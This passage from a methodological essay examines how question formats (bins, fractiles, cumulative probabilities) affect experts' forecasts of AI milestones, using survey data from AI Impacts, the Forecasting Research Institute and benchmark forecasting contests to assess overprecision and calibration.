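We cannot tell which range is better until the milestone arrives. If it arrives in 5 years, the first range misses by 2 years and has an interval score (lower is better) of 90 + 20 × 2 = 130, while the second scores 44. If it takes 70 years, the first scores 90, while the second misses by 22 years and scores 44 + 20 × 22 = 484.

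AI Impacts combines the researchers' forecasts by averaging their curves, F(t), at each year, giving the two formats equal weight. The group's 50% date is the year when this average crosses 50%. In the example, the average of the two curves crosses 50% after about 24 years, which matches the combined date of 2047 in the 2023 survey.

### What could cause the gap

The simple version of partition dependence cannot explain the gap. It predicts that answers to cumulative questions will shift towards 50% but not cross it. The fractile group thought high-level machine intelligence more likely than not within 20 years, so if the cumulative group held the same beliefs, they should also have given it a probability above 50%. Their 50% date of 34 years implies that they gave it less.

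If people treat the three fixed years as creating four bins, an equal split would put 25% in each bin, and therefore 50% within 20 years. The pull at that date is still towards 50%.

There are other possible explanations, which the surveys did not test. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do everything can answer 0% for all three fixed years. In the fractile format, she has to name a date for a 10% chance, which may be earlier than she really believes. Alternatively, the mention of 50 years in the cumulative format may suggest that a wait of that length is reasonable. Without that hint, people answering fractile questions may start from the first date that occurs to them.

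The first explanation would make the fractile dates too early, and the second could make the cumulative dates too late or keep people from overlooking the distant future. Grace and colleagues say they average the two formats because they do not know whether one is more accurate. Averaging is sensible if the truth lies between the two, but the surveys provide no evidence that it does.

### What the gap shows about calibration

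Because these researchers were randomly assigned to a question format, the difference in their answers shows that they do not simply report a firm belief distribution. Cumulative questions produced later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

The gap between the two formats is a difference in the dates people forecast, whereas overprecision concerns the width of their ranges. One group could be about right on average and the other far too late, while both give ranges that are too narrow. To measure overprecision, we would have to compare individual ranges with what happened, for many milestones and separately for each format. In the laboratory, cumulative questions sometimes gave better calibration than fractile questions, but participants were not predicting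 when future inventions would be made.

We also can't treat the cumulative group as if they had filled in bins. We can calculate a probability for each bin by subtracting their answers, but nobody asked them to judge whether 45% was too much for a "21–50 years" bin, and they did not have to assign any probability to "later or never".

The model of partition dependence suggests that AI researchers' answers would change if they filled in bins. Suppose the first researcher's answers were her true beliefs and the pull towards an equal split is 0.3. If she answered three separate cumulative questions, she would give 22% within 10 years and 64% within 50, which leaves 36% for later or never. If she filled in the four bins, she would give 14.5% to the first and 28.5% to the last. She would therefore put less probability at the extremes with bins than with cumulative questions, even though bins usually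 produce wider ranges than direct intervals do. The model clearly misses something about these surveys because it cannot explain the gap between the formats, so this example is a reason to test bins on AI researchers, not a prediction of how they would answer.

### Uncertainty within one person and disagreement between people

The published curves from these surveys are very spread out. In 2023, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. As with the economists' bins, averaging widens the forecast whenever people disagree, so the spread doesn't show that individual AI researchers are suitably uncertain about the date.

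If everyone counts equally, the variance of the average distribution is

total variance = average variance of each person's distribution + variance of people's mean dates

Suppose three researchers expect a milestone in 10, 30 and 80 years, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Each forecast has a variance of 25, but the variance of their mean dates is about 867. The combined distribution therefore has a standard deviation of about 30 years, six times each researcher's own. At most one of them can be close to the truth, so at least two are badly overprecise, but a chart of the combined forecast would make the group look cautious.

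The 2016 answers on full automation of labour show a similar effect. The median answers to the fractile questions were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, but the average curve reached 10% after 20 years. A minority who expect full automation soon can raise the average probability for early dates, even when the typical researcher thinks it very unlikely by then. Some of the difference may also come from the format, because the average curve includes people who answered cumulative questions.

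Researchers disagreed widely about high-level machine intelligence too. In 2016, the combined forecast of those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. That gap is much larger than the effect of question format in the same survey. By 2023, people who had studied in Asia gave a date only 11 years earlier than everyone else. *2022 ai expert survey results* plots individual respondents' curves, which together cover almost every combination of date and probability.

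The researchers may not have realised how much they disagreed. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their own view of the date differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

The confidence intervals in charts of the results measure how precisely AI Impacts has estimated the average curve, so they shrink as more people take part. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was almost four times as large. Grace and colleagues point out that the forecasts themselves had not converged.

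A single median year leaves out all of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, recommends that one-line summaries instead give a range, saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This is better than one year, but it still summarizes a group, and any given researcher may not have given a similar range. If full automation became feasible in 2060, we would learn little from this summary about how many of the individual ranges had included that year.

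### How LEAP and Metaculus ask

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts repeatedly since 2025, using different formats for different subjects. Some questions ask for a cumulative probability, such as the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put this at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Other questions ask for a quantity at a fixed date, such as the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist with by 2030. Portfolio reports that the experts expected 18%, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

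One LEAP question comes close to the partitioned format. It describes scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and on average the experts gave 23% to the "rapid" scenario and 28% to the "slow" one, leaving about half for progress in between. Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, so experts who expected less had no suitable option. Defenders replied that experts could express low expectations elsewhere in the survey, and that their answers there did not seem to conflict with the scenarios they favoured. The critics' claim is that the bins don't cover the whole range, which is the same fault Haran and colleagues found in Freddie Mac's calculator.

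Scenarios also differ from bins of years or test scores because each one combines several developments. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. If AI does only one of these by 2030, the experts have to judge which scenario is the closest match, so two experts with the same expectations could assign different probabilities.

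Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks for more detail about a date than AI Impacts or LEAP does. A forecaster uses sliders to shape a probability curve over a range of dates that the question's author chose, and can also put probability before or after that range. The total stays at 100%, as with SPIES, but she adjusts a smooth curve instead of giving a separate number for each period. She could therefore fail to consider an unlikely decade, which SPIES is meant to prevent. But because she shapes the curve herself, nobody has to fit one to three answers and guess what she believes about other dates.

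Neither project appears to have randomly assigned some people to bins and others to fractiles for the same capability milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute did find, in a 2023 survey about existential risk, that the wording of a question changed people's estimates. On Metaculus, people choose which questions to answer, and everyone forecasting a date uses much the same tool. Comparing the site's ranges with those from LEAP or AI Impacts would therefore mix the effect of the format with differences between the people, the questions and the rewards for accuracy.

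## AI capability forecasts that can now be checked

Forecasts of human-level AI may not resolve for years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Forecasts of test scores resolve sooner. Since 2022, AI systems have often scored higher than forecasters expected, but a forecast can be too low without being overprecise.

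### Test scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. The tests were MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) and Something Something v2 (short videos of people doing things). Forecasters shaped a probability curve for each score instead of filling in bins or naming fractiles.

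Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Where the result fell on the forecasters' curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% | Far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Above the forecast, but not in the far tail |
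| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower | Below the forecast, but not in the far tail |

Hypermind limited how wide a forecaster's curve could be, which partly explains the misses. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without this limit there was a 40% chance his 90% range would have included the MMLU result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 using a tool with no such limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

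Google published Minerva, which raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A sensible forecaster might therefore have wanted a distribution with two peaks, one near the existing record and one far above it. Lifland said he would probably have given high scores more weight if Hypermind had let him combine several curves. Bins would also have let him add that weight. One reader pointed out that scores on another test, LAMBADA, had made a similar jump, from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

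The forecasts for later years were no more accurate. For June 2025, the Hypermind forecasters predicted 52% on MATH, with a range of about 40% to 60%. Steinhardt had thought even this surprisingly high. But the record was already 94.8% at the start of 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

People who forecast after Minerva did better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had published in July 2022, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters, answering a month after him, gave a range that included the MATH result but again put MMLU far too low. Metaculus forecasters put MATH too high. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle 50% of the forecast ran from 70.7% to 79.5%.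 The actual score of 69.6% fell just below that range, but a 50% range should miss half the time.

### Misplaced ranges and narrow ranges

A range can miss because its centre is wrong, or because it is too narrow around a reasonable centre. Suppose the best scores on many tests turn out to follow a bell curve with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each of three made-up forecasters uses a single 90% range for all the tests.

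| Forecaster | 90% range | Hit rate | Results above the range | Results below the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 38.5–71.5% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Centred too low | 23.5–56.5% | 56% | 44% | almost none |
| Too narrow | 47.3–62.7% | 56% | 22% | 22% |

A forecaster whose range is too low can have the same hit rate as one whose range is too narrow, but their misses differ in direction. The narrow range misses equally often on both sides, while nearly all the outcomes that the low range misses are above it, even if it is as wide as a calibrated range. So if AI keeps beating people's forecasts, the first thing to suspect is that they underestimate the speed of progress.

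The two faults also need different corrections. The forecaster who is too low can reach a 90% hit rate by raising both ends of her range by 15 points, without widening it. If she keeps her centre at 40%, she has to widen the range to about 12–68% to reach the same rate. Widening the range lowers her average interval score from 99 to 65, while moving it lowers the score to 41 (lower is better). This matters for bins because, in the 2010 experiments, they widened people's ranges without bringing the midpoints closer to the truth.

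Overprecision and misjudging the pace of progress can overlap. A forecaster who might have misjudged the pace should widen her range to allow for that, and if she doesn't, she is overprecise as well as wrong about the pace. Soll and colleagues found that people tend not to account for this kind of ignorance. But even a forecaster who makes the right allowance will miss on most of a year's questions, all in the same direction, if progress that year is faster than nearly everything she thought plausible. She might then miss very few questions for many years.

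### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or the other risks the tournament covered, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. Participants gave fractiles for quantities such as test scores and tried to persuade each other.

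Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. It gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI outcomes:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
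| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These appear to be the chances of a result at least as good as the real one. If so, the three test scores fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and at the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters'. The Olympiad question asked for a year, so early success falls at a low percentile, about the 9th for experts and the 2nd for superforecasters. Both groups expected slower progress on all four questions, but a 90% range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would have included all four outcomes for the experts and three for the superforecasters.

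These are combined forecasts for each group. Individual participants probably gave narrower ranges and missed more often.

The experts gave the AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The experts did better on these questions, but across all the tournament's resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy.

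The experts did better on AI while expressing less doubt than the superforecasters. In 2023, before the outcomes were known, Steinhardt noticed that the gap between the experts' median and 95th percentile was smaller than the superforecasters' for both MATH and MMLU. The experts' ranges were narrower but better placed, like those of the IT professionals whom McKenzie and colleagues questioned. Steinhardt suggests that some of the superforecasters had not heard about Minerva when they began. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, and the record exceeded that a year early. They passed the test because they raised their forecasts in the later round.

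The tournament's participants gave a 90% range for how much computing power a dollar would buy. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the estimate available when it was written was already outside this range. The participants' forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was also already wrong.

### How shared causes shrink the evidence

Across the test scores and the Olympiad, at most 12 of the 16 forecast ranges (75%) contained the result, when 90% ranges should contain it about 14 times. Hypermind's forecasters were right on at most three of their six ranges over the two years, Steinhardt on both of his own, the tournament's experts on all four of theirs, and its superforecasters on three of four. If all 16 were independent, calibrated forecasters would get 12 or fewer right about 7% of the time.

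They are far from independent. Five of the 16 ranges concern MATH, and larger models trained on more data raised the scores on several tests at once. To see how much this matters, suppose we average the errors on n questions. Each error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With independent questions, it would be σ² divided by the number of questions. So the correlated questions are worth as much as this many independent ones:

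effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent questions. Adding more hardly helps, because 200 would count as 1.99 and no number would count as more than 2.

The figure of 1.9 applies to the average error, which shows whether forecasts were too low overall. Correlated errors affect hit rates less, because a hit does not depend on which side of the centre the result falls. If errors follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the hits of 90% ranges have a correlation of only about 0.16. Twenty such ranges then provide about as much information as five independent ones, which is still too little to distinguish a hit rate of 75% from one of 90%.

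Correlation also makes long runs of misses in one direction much more likely. In the tournament, AI exceeded both groups' median forecasts on all four questions. If the questions were independent, this would happen to calibrated forecasters 1 time in 16. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, it would happen 1 time in 5. Errors have this correlation if each is the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all the questions and one specific to each. All four errors are positive only if the shared part outweighs each of the four specific parts, which in effect means it has to be the largest of five equally variable numbers.

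The same reasoning gives 1 in 21 for a run of 20 questions, compared with about one in a million if the questions were independent. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true figure will depend on the questions. Two maths tests probably have more in common than a maths test and a forecast of robot sales.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

LEAP, which surveys its experts every month, will produce more results, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but a few near-term ones already have full or partial answers.

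Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

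This miss may be smaller than it looks, because the score comes from a small set of problems. The website changes its problems over time, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. One reader commented that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. So although the record rose from 7% to 33%, the number of problems that at least one model could solve may have risen only from three to five.

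With so few problems, luck matters. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If five models of that ability took the test independently, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would do so. The question will also resolve at 33% or higher even if later models do worse on new problems, so later low scores cannot cancel out a lucky high one. A forecaster should have allowed for this by raising the upper end of her range.

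The result is above the median expert's central forecast, but the institute's summary does not give its percentile. The summary does give a range for some other questions. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. A similar pair of numbers for the programming test would be much more useful for judging overprecision than the median is.

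The panel's forecast for software tasks is harder to judge. METR, a research organisation, measures an AI system's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the system can complete with an 80% success rate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, compared with 3.5 hours for the median superforecaster and 3 hours for the median member of the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was 84% of the way from 1.5 hours to the median expert's forecast.

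It is too early to call the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours wrong. It will have been slightly too high if no later model beats the preview by the end of the year, and far too low if the record doubles once more, to 6.2 hours. Some experts may also have known the new figure when they made their forecasts, because the survey did not close until 11 May.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030. In the survey on programming, experts tended to expect more progress when the two groups disagreed.

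In mid-January 2026, a blogger forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the year. By early March, the forecast already looked clearly too low, the blogger writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The blogger had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and at first thought this prediction had failed too. On closer inspection, the result was more ambiguous, so part of the apparent surprise came from the definition of the milestone.

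In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did not beat a rule that continued the existing trend, though the Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used a trend line to estimate that AI systems would match superforecasters in about a year on ForecastBench, the institute's own test comparing the two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. That is about three months earlier than estimated, but a model can be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and still be slightly worse.

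### When progress was slower than forecast

The website AI Digest ran a survey about AI progress in 2025, and its organisers chose the five tests beforehand. This gives a fairer picture than looking only at famous surprises, which would make forecasters seem to underestimate AI every time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, so the table shows the records before and after that announcement.

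| Test | Record at the time (after o3) | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

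The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. These forecasters expected fast progress, and their errors no longer all went in one direction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast also erred in both directions on other subjects, underestimating AI companies' revenue growth and overestimating how much the public would care about AI.

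People who expect very fast progress can also predict it too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over their own development within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, by the same team, found that real progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. By the team's calculation, progress at the slower pace would lead from fully automated coding in mid-2028 to superintelligence in mid-2030.

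The tournament's participants overestimated progress in at least two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Their low forecasts for AI therefore probably came from their beliefs about AI rather than a general tendency to expect little change.

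### Ranges that cannot all be right

We can sometimes find overprecision before the outcome is known. If people's ranges barely overlap, most of the ranges must be wrong whatever happens. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's ranges with those that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used in its model of AI progress.

| Quantity | Superforecasters, 90% range | Experts, 90% range | Epoch AI, 80% range |
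| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Yearly progress in algorithms, in powers of ten | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |

Both of the tournament's ranges for growth in spending are far from Epoch AI's, so if all three describe the same quantity, either Epoch AI or both groups in the tournament must be wrong. The tournament's 90% ranges are also much narrower than Epoch AI's 80% range, although a 90% range should be wider when people are equally uncertain. For algorithms, at the top of the superforecasters' range, systems need about 1.6 times less computing power each year for the same result, while Epoch AI's range goes up to about 4.5 times less.

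When many people answer the same question, comparing their ranges gives an upper limit on the hit rate. Late in 2024, the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked directly for a 90% interval for many quantities, including the percentage of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but Carlini (2025) found in *AI forecasting retrospective* that no single result would fall inside more than half of the ranges. He saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to transform the economy and among those who thought it was a fad.

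Ranges that don't overlap are stronger evidence of overprecision than a run of misses. Suppose five people forecast 40–60% and five others forecast 80–95%. If the result is 90%, the first five were too low, and we might blame a surprising year. But if it is 50%, the other five were wrong instead. At least half of them will be wrong whatever the result, so an unexpected jump in AI progress cannot explain the misses. Each person gave too little probability to the other group being right.

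Carlini's readers chose to take part and may have been more confident than people who did not. They also all answered in the direct interval format, which gave the narrowest ranges in most of the laboratory comparisons. If he had randomly assigned half of them to use bins instead, the overlap between their ranges could have shown within weeks whether bins made any difference, years before the forecasts resolve.

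## Carrying the method over to AI milestones

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to use bins or another format and compared their ranges. Any claim that SPIES would help them predict when a milestone will be reached is therefore an inference from studies of other people answering different questions.

The closest thing to a test is AI Impacts' comparison of cumulative and fractile questions, which had no bins for dates. However, Grace and colleagues did ask AI researchers one partitioned question in the 2023 survey. The researchers had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all of them also answered one of three separate questions about the chance that AI causes human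 extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the average answers to those questions ranged from 14% to 19%.

If disempowerment counts as extremely bad, the 9% from the question with bins should have been the highest of these figures, because that question also covered other disasters and was conditional on the machines arriving. Partition dependence would explain the reversal, since a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50% and a question with more bins pulls them towards a smaller share. But the medians hardly differed (5% with bins, 5% to 10% without) and the questions were worded differently, so this is only weak evidence that AI researchers respond to bins as other people do.

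Bins would at least rule out one mistake. In the same survey, 196 people gave answers in which the chance that AI had reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. Seven of them gave probabilities for the fixed years that added up to 100%, perhaps because they read the cumulative question as a set of bins.

### How the AI question differs from the laboratory tasks

People in the 2010 experiments knew roughly where the answers could lie. A president first elected in the 20th century won between 1900 and 1999, and temperatures in Pittsburgh never reach 200°F. An AI milestone has no such limits on its date and may never happen.

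*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey of when AI researchers expect the first AI system with experiences of its own, shows how badly people handle an open-ended scale. Among those who answered fractile questions, the median year for a 90% chance was 2100, but the mean was 2254 because a few people named very distant dates. The survey also asked 520 researchers for the chance that such a system will never exist. Their median answer was 10%, and a quarter of them said 50% or more.

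Someone who gives "never" a 50% chance cannot consistently name a year by which the chance of arrival is 90%. Yet 239 people in the fractile group named a year for 90%, only five fewer than named one for 50%. If a quarter of that group also gave "never" such a high chance, about 60 people contradicted themselves, unless the survey had told them to leave "never" aside when giving dates. With bins, respondents have to divide the same 100% between "never" and the dates.

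The lack of a limit should therefore strengthen the effect of bins, since forecasters have more to overlook, though this is an inference. Unfortunately, the question writer also has to set a limit where no natural one exists, so the width of the range will depend more on the writer's choices. The same problem affects other quantities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine security experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One suggested reason is that a probability cannot go above 100%.

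The effect should be weaker for experts who have already had time to think about the question. Few laboratory participants had wondered about Taft's first election before the experiment, so they could easily have noticed dates they had missed when they saw a row of decades. An AI researcher may have argued about milestone dates for years and already considered the early and late ones. But a researcher answering a long survey in one sitting may not think much harder than a laboratory participant, so the difference could be smaller than it seems.

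AI researchers have had no feedback on these dates, and bins do not provide it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, warns that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant and vague ones. It cites a study by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had already failed. The economists in the Philadelphia survey used bins and had decades of outcomes to learn from, but they were still overprecise about growth more than six quarters ahead. Bins alone are therefore unlikely to make AI researchers well calibrated over 20 years.

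Disputed definitions should also weaken the effect. Anyone can look up the high temperature in Washington, but the RAND review lists at least eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), from doing most economically valuable work to changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Forecasting Research Institute gives LEAP's experts a strict definition: AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Narrower milestones are also hard to define. One question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems uses the phrase "substantially assisting", which the forecaster in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* calls highly subjective. The institute leaves five mathematicians to decide whether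 AI has met that standard.

A forecaster should widen her range to allow for this. Suppose she is 70% sure that the judges will read a milestone loosely. Her 90% range is 2028–2040 on the loose reading and 2035–2060 on the strict one. She needs to leave 5% of her probability above the upper end of her combined range. Practically all of that 5% comes from the strict reading, to which she gives a 30% chance, so her upper end should be the year that leaves a sixth of the strict reading's probability beyond it. With a bell curve, that is about 2055, compared with 2040 if she considers only the more likely reading.

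Bins would prompt the forecaster to consider the 2040s and 2050s, but they wouldn't remind her that the judges might interpret the question differently. Soll and colleagues found that people who used sliders for every bin still failed to allow for their own ignorance, and misreading a definition is a similar kind of ignorance.

Experts can disagree this way even about a single step in a cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes two estimates of the chance that ransomware attackers inside a small company's network collect its files. One 90% range is 75–95% and the other is 10–40%. Both could be right about different companies, because the higher estimate assumes that few small companies encrypt their data or watch for large transfers, while the lower one assumes cloud storage with audit logs.

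Finally, AI researchers know a great deal about how AI systems work, but they don't necessarily know how fast the systems will improve. Grace and colleagues describe their participants as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Superforecasters have the opposite strengths, and the RAND review finds no empirical basis for deciding whose judgment should count for more. In two of Fox and Clemen's studies, bins had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. If the relevant knowledge is about rates of progress, bins may influence AI researchers nearly as much as they influence laypeople. That influence will improve the researchers' ranges only if the bins are spread around the right dates.

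### What AI risk researchers ask instead

Researchers who ask experts for numerical estimates about AI have mostly used the four-step method, in which each expert sets her own range and then says how confident she is in it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses this method with the stated aim of reducing overconfidence, and lets experts give any confidence from 50% to 100%.

The nine experts in the cybersecurity study answered in the same way. The study follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again. The protocol's designers argue that experts make fewer systematic errors when they choose their own limits and confidence level. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also uses the protocol, partly because experts can take part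 remotely and the discussion helps clear up ambiguous wording. Its experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve on a cybersecurity test, and estimated the probability that a criminal group with that model would develop and deploy malware.

Two studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, with 24 and 34 experts, give some direct evidence for this. They compared the four steps with a three-point format, which asks for two limits and a best guess at a fixed confidence level. Overconfidence was about 0.61 standard deviations lower with the four steps, though with so few experts the size of the benefit is uncertain. The cybersecurity study tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they suspect that they, not the group, are wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38, varying from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8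 for another. The study could not measure calibration, because nobody knows the true values.

Workload is a practical reason to avoid bins. A single ransomware scenario had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert faced 50 questions. Four numbers per question comes to 200 numbers per expert, and six bins per question would raise that to 300, not counting revisions. The organisers approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part.

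The four steps leave the analyst to decide what lies beyond the expert's limits. For quantities with no natural maximum, the cybersecurity study fits a PERT distribution, a curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose average is

(a + 4m + b)/6

The curve gives no probability to anything above b. The study's stated reason for using bounded curves is that they prevent impossible estimates, but they also exclude possible ones that no expert mentioned.

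Other projects ask for a single probability. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. A single probability suits a yes-or-no outcome but gives no range.

Some researchers now put such questions to language models. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel of models with different expert personas gives point estimates, plausible ranges and reasons, then revises them after reading a summary. Because the procedure is automatic, researchers could easily put the same question to the panel in all four formats, changing nothing else, although the results would show how language models rather than people respond to each format.

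The choice of format gets much less attention than the choice of forecaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of an expert workshop, compares human specialists, superforecasters and simulated experts as sources of estimates. Its research priorities include testing superforecasters and language models, but not whether bins, fractiles or the four steps give better ranges.

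### A partitioned question for one milestone

AI Impacts has asked researchers when AI will be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. A question writer could make that precise enough to settle:

*When will a robot first install all the electrical wiring in a newly built house of at least 100 square metres, without human help, so that the local inspector passes it at the first inspection?*

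The table shows one invented respondent's answers at the end of 2026.

| Bin | Longest wait in the bin | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2028 | 2 years | 4% | 4% |
| 2029–2031 | 5 years | 12% | 16% |
| 2032–2036 | 10 years | 26% | 42% |
| 2037–2046 | 20 years | 30% | 72% |
| 2047–2066 | 40 years | 16% | 88% |
| Later or never | none | 12% | 100% |

To find a fractile, we look for the bin in which the running total passes the target, and assume that probability is even within that bin:

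date = start of bin + length of bin × (target − total before the bin) / probability of the bin

Her total passes 50% in the 2037–2046 bin, so her median is 10 × (50 − 42)/30, or about 2.7 years, after the end of 2036, which is August 2039. The total passes 5% in the 2029–2031 bin, so her 5% point is 3 × (5 − 4)/12, or 0.25 years, after the end of 2028, which is March 2029.

Her probabilities add up to 88% by the end of 2066, and the other 12% isn't assigned to any date, so her 95% point has no date. In general, if the last bin holds more than 5%, the total is still below 95% where that bin begins, so a central 90% range has no finite upper end.

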